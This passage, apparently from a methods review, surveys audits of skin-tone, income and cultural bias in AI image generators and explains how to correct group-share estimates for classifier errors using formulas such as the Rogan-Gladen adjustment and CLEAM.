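Agreement between annotators is much lower if only exact matches count. Matias and colleagues collected 42,313 images of 3,564 people, and one annotator gave each person a Monk tone. Two others independently labelled 1,000 of these people, 100 from each tone. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. The intraclass correlation was 0.939.

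These figures are compatible because exact agreement counts a one-tone difference as just as wrong as a five-tone difference. Suppose two annotators agree on 39% of people, differ by one tone on 49% and differ by two on the remaining 12%. The average squared difference is 0.49 × 1 + 0.12 × 4, or 0.97. Half of that, about 0.49, is each annotator's error variance. Labels spread evenly over ten tones have a variance of 8.25. The intraclass correlation is then about 1 − 0.49/8.25, or 0.94, which matches the published value.

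An intraclass correlation this high may not carry over to an audit, because Matias and colleagues chose equal numbers of people from every tone, while image generators mostly draw light skin. GPT Image's Monk tones had a standard deviation of about 1.5, or a variance of about 2.25. With the same disagreements, the intraclass correlation on those images would be about 0.78. An auditor who reports agreement should measure it on the audit's own images and also give the share within one tone.

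Errors between neighbouring tones have little effect on a comparison of very light and very dark skin, but they matter a great deal when an auditor divides the scale into "light" (1 to 5) and "dark" (6 to 10), because every mistake between 5 and 6 puts a person in the wrong group.

Programs that rely on colour alone did badly on Matias and colleagues' photographs. One existing tool chose the right tone 12% of the time and came within one tone 28% of the time, about the same as random guessing. The team's own colour-based classifier was exactly right 34% of the time and within one tone 72% of the time on new people from the same collection, but it was exactly right only 7% to 18% of the time on other datasets.

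Matias and colleagues' best model, a neural network called SkinToneNet, was exactly right 43% of the time and within one tone 87% of the time, close to the human annotators. It worked better with the whole picture than with only the skin, and they think this is because the surroundings help it separate lighting from skin tone. If so, the mask that removes the eyes and lips in a colour pipeline also removes useful evidence, and the pipeline's lighting correction has to make up for the loss. All these results come from photographs of real people, mostly taken in uncontrolled conditions. Generated ID-style portraits should be easier to measure, but none of these studies tested the same programs on them against human labels.

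### Income in the prompt

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) studied whether image generators associate lighter skin with money, using a vision-language model to label skin tone. Colourism is unequal treatment based on skin tone, within and between racial groups.

The researchers first compared how three vision-language models and 60 volunteers labelled skin tone in Schumann and colleagues' photographs. They recruited the volunteers through a survey advertised with QR codes on a Munich university campus, and each volunteer labelled 108 photographs. The last column of the table shows agreement with Monk's labels after the researchers grouped the tones into three bands.

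| Labeller | Average error, in tones | Exact matches | Kappa, three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 27% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% | 0.57 |
| 60 volunteers | 1.46 | 26% | 0.34 |

GPT-5 mini also did better than the best individual volunteer, but the median label from Schumann and colleagues' trained annotators was closer to Monk's, differing by 0.78 tones on average. The photographs have also been public since 2023, so they may have been in the models' training data.

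For the audit, Maurya and colleagues prompted three commercial generators for ID-style portraits of people in 210 occupations. For each occupation, one prompt described the person as "from a high income family" and another as "from a low income family". Each prompt also had a second version that added a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup. With one image per prompt from each generator, this produced 2,515 usable portraits. GPT-5 mini then assigned each one a tone on the Monk scale.

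| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 (1.41 to 1.67) |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 (1.48 to 1.72) |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.95) |

All three generators produced images of people with darker skin when the prompt mentioned low income. Across the generators, 96% of the high-income portraits had skin tones 1 to 5, compared with 69% of the low-income portraits. The gap between the two groups was slightly smaller with the stricter prompts (1.52 tones instead of 1.69 for GPT-5 Image Mini), but for every generator this reduction could be due to chance. Makeup and backgrounds therefore don't explain most of the effect.

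Clothing might explain some of the gap. GPT-5 mini saw the whole portrait, and the prompts didn't specify clothing, so worn-out clothes could have led it to choose a darker tone for the same skin. The researchers tested it only on photographs of real people and acknowledge that it might behave differently on generated images. Measuring the pixels as well would be an easy check. Such an error seems unlikely to account for a gap of a tone and a half, but it could make the gap look larger than it is.

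These averages can't be compared directly with Balestri's because the OpenAI models, prompts and measuring methods were different. In Balestri's audit, Google's model generated people with darker skin than OpenAI's did, and here the order is reversed.

Mucher and colleagues tested for a link between skin tone and income in a different way, by measuring the skin lightness of people Gemini had labelled Black in Flux Schnell's images of occupations with different median earnings. They found no significant link between lighter skin and higher pay. Some lower-paid jobs that people associate with women, such as nail technician and nursing assistant, had relatively light-skinned workers.

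The two results don't contradict each other. Maurya and colleagues stated the family's income in the prompt, while Mucher and colleagues relied on the model to associate a job with its pay. Mucher and colleagues also looked only within one racial label. Maurya and colleagues did not label race, so their effect could come from drawing different racial groups for rich and poor families, darkening people within a group, or both. The null result also comes from one generator and a limited set of images, so it could have missed a weak association.

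The *GLEaN* audit (2026), which gives each prompt label a single Monk tone, also found little sign of a simple link between skin tone and pay. Bankers, lawyers and architects had the same tone, 6, as janitors, farmers and construction workers. The darkest tones were for labels related to crime and migration: 8 for "felon", "inmate" and "immigrant", and 9 for "convict" and "deportee". A single value per label doesn't show how much the images varied, but the pattern is a reason not to treat occupation, income and social stigma as the same thing.

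In Mucher and colleagues' audit, the choice of generator made a much larger difference to skin tone than pay did. People labelled Black were nearly 19 L* points darker on average in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's images than in Imagen 4 Fast's. Imagen also drew lighter Asian and Hispanic people than Stable Diffusion and Flux Schnell did. Flux Schnell's Black-labelled people tended to be lighter when the prompt named a job than when it named a place or surname, a difference that an audit using only occupations could easily have missed.

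### What developers publish

Developers can measure their own models at a scale that outside researchers can't afford. Google's report *Imagen 3* (2024) gives two sets of skin-tone shares for its model, both from classifiers. One set comes from general prompts for people, and the other comes from 100 images for each of 140 professions.

| Monk tones | General prompts, Imagen 2 | General prompts, Imagen 3 | Professions, Imagen 2 | Professions, Imagen 3 |
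|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 71% | 59% |
| 4 to 6 | 21.9% | 18.1% | 24% | 27% |
| 7 to 8 | 8.1% | 16.7% | 5% | 13% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.3% |

The newer model drew more dark-skinned people, but the two darkest tones were still nearly absent. In the profession test, they made up 0.3% of images, or about 42 of 14,000. Google also reported that the share of general prompts whose images all fell into the same band of tones dropped from 26% to 20%. This measure is helpful because totals could look balanced even if a model drew lawyers with light skin and felons with dark skin. Google gave no error rate for the classifier and no breakdown by profession, so readers can't tell how many people near the border between tones 3 and 4 were put in the wrong band or which jobs changed.

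Imagen 3 is now an old model. Among documents for newer models, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, contain no figures for skin tone, race or gender. They concentrate on how often the safeguards stop sexual, violent or otherwise prohibited images, and on biological and cybersecurity risks. Anyone who wants to know whether ChatGPT Images 2.5 still has the light-skinned default that Balestri measured in GPT Image 1.5 would have to generate images and measure the skin tones in them.

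## Measuring culture in generated scenes

"Cultural bias" can mean at least four things, and an audit has to start by separating them. The first is which culture appears when a prompt such as "a wedding" names none. The second is whether the picture is accurate when the prompt does name a culture. The third is whether the generator reduces that culture to a few symbols over many pictures. The fourth is whether people from the culture would find the pictures insulting or stereotyped.

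The same images can pass one of these tests and fail another. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators with the prompt "People celebrating a festival in India." The table shows what can and can't be concluded from the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Question | What the auditor checks | Gemini's 15 festival images |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Which culture appears when the prompt names none | Not tested, because the prompt names India |
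| Correctness | Whether a named culture looks right | Passed: every image matched a real Indian festival |
| Narrowness | How much of the culture appears over many images | Failed: every image showed Holi or Diwali |
| Offence | Whether people from the culture object | Not tested, because no viewers rated the images |

Conversely, a set of Hindu, Muslim, Sikh and Christian weddings, all with the wrong clothes, would do well on narrowness but badly on correctness. ENTIGEN's wedding test sorted images only into Western and non-Western, so it could not have detected either problem.

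### Assigning pictures to cultures

To find out which culture a generator defaults to, an auditor has to assign each picture to a culture. *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, CultureBench, with 7,932 pictures from the web that represent 15 language or region groups. Each picture has one caption that names a culture or its style, such as "people wearing Chinese clothes", and another with only the plain noun. The team translated the captions into the local languages and used them as prompts for two multilingual generators, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion. Two vision-language models then assigned each generated image to one of the 15 groups or labelled it "unrecognisable", which avoids forced guesses about images such as a couple cutting a cake in a plain white room. The score is the share of images assigned to the intended group.

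When the prompt named the culture, AltDiffusion scored 44% and PEA-Diffusion 36%. Both did much worse with the plain nouns, which often produced culturally neutral or English-looking pictures. Shi and colleagues conclude that the generators have learned about the cultures but that plain prompts don't activate this knowledge. They found a small set of features inside PEA-Diffusion that respond to cultural words. Switching these off cut its score from 36% to 8%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen features lowered it only to 33%. This is good evidence that the generator relies on those features. But more than half of the images missed the intended group even when the prompt named it, so missing knowledge may be part of the problem.

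A perfect score on this test would not be ideal either, because every picture would need a visible sign of its location, and many real weddings and living rooms have none. A generator could raise its score by putting a pagoda behind every Chinese couple. Language groups are also imprecise, since a Portuguese prompt might come from Lisbon or São Paulo.

The language of a prompt can even compete with a culture that the prompt names. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, short for "surface over semantics", tested prompts such as "a photo of a German person" for 171 cultural identities. Native speakers translated the English prompts into 13 other languages, and seven generators produced one image for each, about 150,000 in all. The researchers turned every image into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculated

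SoS = cos(sem, e) − cos(sur, e)

Here e is the vector of the image, sem is the average vector of all images of the named culture, and sur is the average vector of all images from prompts in that language. Suppose an image of a German person, generated from a Hindi prompt, has a similarity of 0.80 to the average German image and 0.85 to the average image from Hindi prompts. The score is −0.05, so the language influenced the image more than the named culture did. Six of the seven generators, all except AltDiffusion, had negative average scores, and each of those six was strongly influenced by at least two languages.

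To check the score, three annotators with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds labelled 450 images. For each image, they chose among the culture named in the prompt, a culture matching the prompt's language and three random others. Their kappa was 0.551. Much of the disagreement involved the random options, and kappa reached 0.77 when the researchers considered only the other two. The SoS score matched the majority label for 74% of images, slightly below the 78% for a simpler method that compares images with captions, though SoS did better when the researchers excluded English prompts. Three people can't have first-hand knowledge of 171 cultures, so these labels record what looks German or Ethiopian to an outsider. They are enough to test whether the prompt's language changes the image, but they can't show whether the image depicts a culture accurately.

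The two studies seem to contradict each other, because Shi and colleagues found that a prompt's language had too little effect on the culture shown, while Holtermann and colleagues found that it had too much. The choice of generators may explain part of this. Both studies tested AltDiffusion, which was the only generator in Holtermann and colleagues' study that mostly followed the named culture. The scores also measure different things. An image can resemble other images from Hindi prompts without looking Indian, especially if the generator handles Hindi poorly and produces something generic. Holtermann and colleagues also mainly used prompts for people, with houses as an extra check, so their results may not apply to weddings or meals.

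### What a wedding needs besides a couple

The prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire, but a viewer who knows Hindu weddings will look for both. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) call these expectations implicit and those stated in the prompt explicit. They tested both kinds in ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

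The team started from descriptions of customs in the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource based on community interviews. A language model turned these into short prompts about greetings, etiquette, family, religion and important dates, and three people from the relevant country checked each prompt. Four generators (GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux) produced 3,637 images from the 983 prompts that passed. Three annotators from the relevant country scored each image 1 for a good match to the prompt, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for a poor one, and explained any score below 1.

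In 44% of the ratings, something was missing or wrong. Nayak and colleagues report that 68% of these failures involved explicit expectations and 49% implicit ones; some involved both. Raters faulted only explicit elements in about 22% of all ratings, only implicit ones in 14% and both in 8%. The generators therefore often left out things the prompt asked for. No parents appeared for the prompt "Chinese couple receiving parental blessings in traditional attire", and visitors meant to be removing their shoes before entering a Hindu temple kept them on.

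The complaints differed by country. About two-thirds of comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned elements named in the prompt. Annotators in Japan and Iran mostly objected to missing rituals, clothes or settings that the prompt had not mentioned. An audit that checked only the words of the prompt would miss most of the problems these annotators noticed.

The study rated one image per prompt from each generator. To check whether errors were due to chance, the team generated four images for each of 20 prompts that had already produced a cultural error, and in every case at least three of the four repeated it. This suggests that one bad image usually reflects a lasting problem, but it doesn't show that a prompt with one good image will produce good ones reliably. The ranking of generators also leaves out many family scenes, because Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mostly under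 a rule against depicting children, and the team compared generators only on prompts that all four accepted.

In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied things that rarely appear in generators' training data. They used Wikimedia's database to select 300 foods, artworks, garments, buildings, celebrations and people from 64 countries, and varied how much detail the prompt gave about each. For example, the prompt "Banku", the name of a Ghanaian dumpling, produced an image of a bank. Adding "Ghana" produced a man, and only adding "dumpling" produced food, though a Ghanaian viewer might still object that it looked like any other dumpling.

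Rege and colleagues use such changes to estimate how much a generator has learned, without collecting real photographs. One of their scores compares images generated from the name alone with images generated from the general category. Pierogi score 0.83 because the generator already draws a dumpling from the name, while banku scores 0.49. The score is easy to calculate, but a generator that drew the same generic dumpling for every name would score very well.

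Human ratings are more informative here. Three people from each country rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to find such an image in their country. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 2.99 and the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 2.72. The two models' scores in a public contest, where people choose the better of two images, imply that the newer one would win 93% of the time. Most of the improvement people see in new generators evidently has little to do with how they depict rarely pictured cultures.

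### Holi, Diwali and little else

Checking each image separately for correctness can't show that a set of images is too narrow. A hundred pictures of Holi could all be accurate and still represent Indian festivals poorly, because they leave out every other festival.

Jaiswal and colleagues generated 100 festival images with each of three small open models and 15 with Gemini. A language model wrote a caption for each image, and a program searched the captions for keywords. The accuracy score is the share of images whose captions contain at least one correct cultural marker. The narrowness score is

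S / (S + D + ε)

where S counts stereotyped terms in the captions, D counts terms that indicate variety, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the program found only stereotyped terms.

| Generator | Narrowness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 |
| BK-SDM Base | 0.93 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Koala Lightning | 0.54 |

Gemini also had a perfect accuracy score of 1.00, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 0.96. The accuracy formula requires only one correct marker per image. Jaiswal and colleagues write in their methods that a model which turned every Indian festival into Holi or Diwali would get a low accuracy score, but Gemini did this and scored 1.00. Accuracy and narrowness need separate scores, as the researchers argue in their conclusion.

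The finding about Gemini is plausible but rests on one prompt and 15 images. If all 15 show one of two festivals, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 78% to 100%, so as many as one image in five might show something else. The captions may also be wrong, since no person checked the labels. A captioning model that writes "Diwali" whenever it sees oil lamps would make the images seem less varied than they are. The paper names ChatGPT-5 as the captioning model in one place and Gemini in another.

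The test also lacks a reference distribution. Holi and Diwali are among India's biggest festivals, so a fair sample would contain many images of both. An auditor could ask Indian annotators to name the festival in each of several hundred images and publish the counts, so readers could judge whether Diwali is overrepresented. Testing several prompt wordings would also help, because "a harvest festival in Tamil Nadu" might show that the generator can draw Pongal even though it never does so without a more specific prompt.

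Automatic measures of visual variety are an imperfect substitute for measures of cultural variety. Nayak and colleagues used one to estimate that Flux produced an average of 1.5 distinct images per set of four. This is strong evidence of repetition, but the measure doesn't distinguish four different festivals from one festival shown from four angles.

### Accurate pictures that people still dislike

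Offence is the hardest of the four to measure, because only viewers can report it. Nayak and colleagues asked annotators whether each image showed a stereotype about the annotators' own culture, meaning a narrow, over-generalised or inaccurate view of it. The annotators flagged 10% to 16% of images, depending on the generator, and did so most often for Asian countries, particularly Japan and Iran.

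Flux had the fewest flags but also matched the prompts worst, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.85 for GPT-Image. A generator that draws scenes with few cultural details can avoid stereotypes but fail the correctness test. In six of the ten countries, annotators found the two commercial models more stereotyped than the open ones, although the commercial models followed the prompts better. Rege and colleagues similarly found that higher-quality generators relied on cultural stereotypes.

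These flags probably understate the problem, because each annotator saw one image per prompt from a generator, and a stereotype is often noticeable only when it repeats across images. For example, people might object if a generator put every Japanese woman in a kimono, but probably not if they saw only one such image. Showing annotators a grid of 20 images from the same prompt would test for stereotyping better and take little more time than showing them a few single images.

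### People who know the culture

Nayak and colleagues required annotators to have been born in the country whose images they judged, hold its nationality, have spent most of their first 18 years there and still live there. They dropped the last condition for China because they could not find enough people. They also required at least 25 annotators per country, so that one person's taste could not dominate, and recruited between 25 (Japan) and 83 (South Africa). Rege and colleagues recruited by nationality and asked workers to confirm that they identified with the culture.

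Even strict rules for choosing annotators don't guarantee that they know the culture they are judging. India contains many traditions, and an annotator who grew up in one may know little about another. One Indian annotator marked down a picture of Sikh schoolchildren because "Girl Sikh children don't wear turbans", although some Sikh girls and women do. The rules also exclude people who have moved abroad, who may know the customs just as well.

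| Study | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues | Three people from the country shown | 0.32 (match to prompt) |
| Holtermann and colleagues | Three people judging 171 cultures | 0.55 (which culture) |

The first figure is Krippendorff's alpha and the second is Fleiss' kappa, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, people agreed less about their own country than outsiders did about other countries, probably because the two groups answered different questions. Outsiders picked a country from a short list, while locals judged whether a scene was right and probably found more to disagree about because they knew more.

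Annotators sometimes saw the same fault but scored it differently. Two Chinese annotators complained that the porridge in a picture of the Laba Festival wasn't Laba porridge, but one gave the picture 0 and the other 0.5. Scores also varied with age and gender. Annotators aged 45 or older gave an average of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those under 25, while random splits of the annotators differed by only 0.01. In Chile the gap was much wider, 0.45 against 0.77, but the older group must have been small, since the 35 Chilean annotators had an average age of 31. In China, men gave an average of 0.70 and women 0.60. An auditor who recruits only young people online could therefore get a better result for the same images, so the annotators' ages belong in the report alongside their nationality.

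Knowledgeable judges don't necessarily cost much per hour. Rege and colleagues paid $8, the minimum on their recruitment platform, and Nayak and colleagues paid $10 to $15. The number of ratings is the larger expense. At two minutes per rating, Nayak and colleagues' 10,911 ratings would have taken about 364 hours and cost $3,600 to $5,500 before platform fees. ENTIGEN's labels, by comparison, cost about $60. Every additional country also needs its own annotators, since a Polish annotator can't rate images for Iran.

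### Where machine judges go wrong

These costs make vision-language models attractive as judges, and they do some of the judging well. Shi and colleagues report that in a pilot study their two models assigned images to cultures much as people did. In Nayak and colleagues' comparison, the best automatic judge of how well an image matched its prompt had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the annotators, not far below the 0.38 between annotators.

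However, a judge can give a score similar to a human's for different reasons. The team asked four language models to compare the explanations of a judge based on GPT-4o with those of the human annotators. The average overlap was only 2.19 on a scale of 1 to 5. Giving the judge the annotators' guidelines raised this to 2.37. Such a judge might rank generators about right, but a developer who used its comments to decide what to fix would often fix the wrong things.

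Rege and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was better at recognising objects than at judging whether they fitted the culture. Its ratings of whether an image showed the named thing correlated with human ratings at 0.37 to 0.41, but its ratings of how likely the image was in the country in question correlated at only 0.17 to 0.27. It described an image of Chuseok, a Korean festival, as accurate to Chinese culture. Mistakes like this were especially common for countries such as Nigeria, Ghana and Iran, where an auditor would also have the most trouble finding annotators.

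In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when two groups disagree. They generated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half American in style and half Chinese, and wrote questions about each that had no factual answer. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in China tend to associate it with fresh, reliable meals. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures and paid $20 an hour, answered on a scale of 1 to 5.

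The American and Chinese groups placed the images almost identically on a scale from Chinese to American. Their evaluations of the images were almost uncorrelated (−0.12), although each group agreed well internally (alpha 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese). This shows that recognising a culture and evaluating it are separate tasks, and that a judge who is good at one may be poor at the other. The result doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because the researchers deliberately included many items likely to divide the groups.

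Six models, three American and three Chinese, then rated the same images. The table shows their average distance from each group's ratings, in points.

| Images | Distance from American annotators | Distance from Chinese annotators |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Leniency explains much of why the models' ratings are closer to those of whichever group the images belong to, which can look like respect for local opinion. On average, both groups rated images of their own culture higher, and the models gave a 1 or 2 in only 6% to 16% of their ratings. On 213 items that the Americans had rated 2 or lower, the models went that low at most 24% of the time. Instructing them to answer as an American helped only a little, and showing them five human ratings as examples didn't help at all. Where a model came from made a difference of only about 0.1 points. Lee, Sharma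 and colleagues argue that the models still lean towards the Chinese ratings of Chinese images after these corrections, so leniency may not be the full explanation.

This leniency is a serious flaw in an audit of culture, because a judge that rarely uses the bottom of the scale will pass many of the failures the audit is meant to find. Before trusting a machine judge, auditors can give it some images that local annotators have already rejected and check how many it also rejects.

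### Values without landmarks

A picture can also convey a culture without any recognisable dress or food. In a wedding scene, the couple might bow to their parents or sit among them as equals. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, treat this as another kind of default. They wrote neutral prompts such as "a family setting the rules for their home" and checked which values the images expressed, using six pairs of opposites from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as hierarchy and equality. For each pair, the score is

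S = (A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

where each term counts the images that support one value, the other or both. If 20 images show only hierarchy, 60 only equality and 20 both, S is −0.4. Images that support neither drop out of the count, so S would still be −0.4 if there were a thousand of those.

Across 960 scenarios, all six systems leaned towards equality, individual autonomy and enjoyment over restraint. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese changed no score by more than 0.09 on average. Setting the scene in China rather than the United States had a larger effect, moving the images towards hierarchy by 0.31, but most of the overall leanings stayed the same. In one example, the guest bowed slightly and offered a gift with both hands to an older host. The weak effect of language doesn't contradict the earlier result from Holtermann and colleagues, who tested older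 systems and used different measurements.

All of these scores come from AI models. Three models propose visual evidence for each value, such as a teacher leaning in to listen to a student, three check it, and the majority decides. Nine human annotators, three per image, reviewed the evidence for 60 images. They agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, and the models' decisions agreed with the human majority at a kappa of 0.65. This agreement is respectable for such an abstract question, but the annotators mostly accepted or rejected evidence the models had already found. People who looked at the images without suggestions might have noticed other things.

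Lyu and colleagues also tried a method that needs fewer resources, in which the models propose the evidence from the prompt before seeing any image. Its kappa with the human majority was 0.58, only slightly lower than when the models saw the images first. But the two methods gave opposite results on Hofstede's scale for how far people avoid uncertainty, with the systems leaning towards caution under one and away from it under the other. The human reviewers favoured the method in which the models saw the images first, because the other had missed evidence in the images.

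## Estimating group shares when labels are wrong or missing

Even an accurate classifier can badly misstate the share of a rare group. Suppose 5% of a generator's images show people whom viewers would call Middle Eastern. A classifier finds 85% of them (its true-positive rate) and gives the same label to 3% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). In 1,000 images, that makes about 42 correct "Middle Eastern" labels and 29 wrong ones, so about two in five of these labels are wrong, and the auditor reports a share of 7.1% instead of 5%.

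An auditor who knows both rates can undo the error. If p is the true share, then

observed share = p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

and solving for p gives

p = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, (7.1 − 3) / (85 − 3) gives 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it under the name "adjusted count".

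The raw count overstates shares below a certain threshold and understates those above it, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With the rates in the example, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 15), or one sixth, and a group with a true share of 60% would be measured at about 52%. Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, call a similar distortion the "pinching effect". They sampled celebrity photographs in known proportions and found that classifier errors made completely one-sided sets look more balanced. On one of their 0-to-1 scales, the average error grew from 0.02 with two groups to 0.12 with sixteen. An auditor who compares raw counts with equal shares will therefore often understate a strong skew.

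### A test on hand-labelled images

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, applied the correction to image generators with a method they called CLEAM. To test it, they needed generated images with known group labels, so Mechanical Turk workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each of StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, which take no prompt. The team labelled about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion in a similar way.

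For each test, the researchers drew 30 batches of 400 images, ran a classifier on them and averaged the 30 observed shares. They then corrected the average with the formula above. For a 95% interval, they took the uncorrected average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√30, where s is the standard deviation of the batch shares, and corrected both ends in the same way.

One classifier labelled a share of 0.610 of StyleGAN2's faces as women. It correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, so it mislabelled 1.7% of men as women. Correcting for these errors gives a share of (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017), or 0.638, compared with a hand-labelled share of 0.642. The corrected interval, 0.629 to 0.646, includes the hand-labelled share, but the uncorrected interval, 0.602 to 0.618, does not.

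| Images and classifier | Right about women | Right about men | Observed share of women | Corrected | Hand-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 0.610 | 0.638 | 0.642 |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 0.532 | 0.636 | 0.642 |
| Stable Diffusion ("an individual"), CLIP | 99.8% | 97.5% | 0.203 | 0.187 | 0.186 |

The published rates for VGG-16 give a corrected share of 0.626, not 0.636, so one of the printed figures is probably slightly off. Either value is far closer to the truth than 0.532. The Stable Diffusion result shows the opposite error, in which a classifier that is nearly 99% accurate overcounts a minority.

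Teo and colleagues warn that some published improvements in generators' fairness, including one of their own, are smaller than the classifiers' measurement errors. The improvements they list range from 0.3% to 2.4%. Without correction, the four classifiers in their main test were off by 5% to 17% on StyleGAN2's images of women and men, though CLIP, which they tested separately, was off by only 1.7%. The warning is fair for any single share, but comparisons between generators are more robust. If a classifier has the same error rates on two generators, the measured difference in a group's share is the true difference multiplied by (true-positive rate − false-positive rate), so it is too small but has the right sign. The improvements are in doubt mainly if the classifier's error rates differ between the two generators.

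All three generators are old, and the tests covered only attributes with two values. But the arithmetic works just as well for estimating the shares of Black people and everyone else in a current generator's output, provided that the auditor has good estimates of the two rates.

### How certain a corrected share is

CLEAM's interval treats the classifier's error rates as exactly known. In practice, an auditor estimates them from a limited number of hand-labelled images. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, who study language models that grade other models' answers, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected share:

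variance ≈ [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

Here o is the observed share in n images, p is the corrected share, and t and f are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The auditor estimated t from m₁ hand-labelled images of people in the group and f from m₀ hand-labelled images of people outside it.

Suppose the auditor in the opening example generated 10,000 images and estimated the rates from 400 people outside the group and 100 inside it. If the rates were exact, the 95% interval around 5% would run from 4.4% to 5.6%. With Lee, Zeng and colleagues' full method, which also adjusts for small samples, it runs from 2.6% to 6.9%. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which is estimated from only 12 mistakes (3% of 400), so generating a million more images would hardly narrow the interval.

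Auditors often check much less than this. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, a researcher agreed with 48 of 50 gender labels, which is compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The correction also needs both rates separately, and a single accuracy figure doesn't provide them.

The difference t − f is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the group. Dividing by J widens the sampling interval. When t is 85% and f is 3%, the interval becomes 1.2 times as wide. If the classifier finds 65% of a group and wrongly assigns 20% of everyone else to it, J is 0.45 and the interval becomes about 2.2 times as wide, so a margin of 3 points grows to 6.7.

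### Several groups at once

With more than two groups, the auditor needs a confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier gives each label to members of each group. The figures below are invented, but classifiers in real audits often confuse White and Latino faces.

| Classifier's label | Truly White | Truly Latino | Truly Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75% | 45% | 2% |
| Latino | 22% | 50% | 3% |
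| Black | 3% | 5% | 95% |

Each observed share adds up contributions from all three true groups:

observed shares = confusion matrix × true shares

If the images are truly 70% White, 20% Latino and 10% Black, the classifier labels 0.75 × 70 + 0.45 × 20 + 0.02 × 10, or 61.7%, as White. It labels 25.7% as Latino and 12.6% as Black. The auditor recovers the true shares by solving the three equations, which amounts to inverting the matrix. Teo and colleagues give a three-group version of CLEAM but did not test it because they had no suitable labelled images.

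The solution is sensitive to small changes. If the classifier happens by chance to label an extra 2% of the images Latino instead of White, the corrected Latino share rises from 20% to 27% and the White share falls from 70% to 63%, while the Black share barely changes. This happens because the columns for White and Latino people are similar, so quite different mixtures of the two groups produce almost the same labels. A small error in the matrix has a similar effect, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also warns. If the matrix has the classifier labeling 22% of White people as Latino but the true rate is 25%, the corrected Latino share is again about 27%.

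If a classifier can't distinguish two groups at all, its confusion matrix has no inverse, and we can't use its labels to estimate how many people belong to each group (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*).

Teo and colleagues found that this matrix method did worse than CLEAM, with an error of 3.4% for women in StyleGAN2's images compared with 0.6% for CLEAM. For two groups, however, inverting the matrix gives exactly the CLEAM formula, so the gap must come from how the team implemented the matrix method.

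Inversion can also produce negative shares. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes searching instead for the true shares that would produce label frequencies closest to those observed. The search can exclude negative values, but it can't recover information missing from the labels.

Merging groups that the classifier confuses is often better than dropping them, which is what Sambandham and Schön did. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of generated faces, includes a version of its accuracy test that combines Indian and Latino people. In the example above, the combined White and Latino share stays near 90% through both disturbances. The auditor loses the separate Latino figure, which was unreliable, but still counts everyone.

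### Error rates from the wrong images

Every correction so far assumes that the classifier has the same error rates for each group on the audited images as on the images used to measure those rates. The group shares may differ between the two sets, but the people in each group must look similar in both. This is a strong assumption when the rates were measured on photographs, because the audited images are generated.

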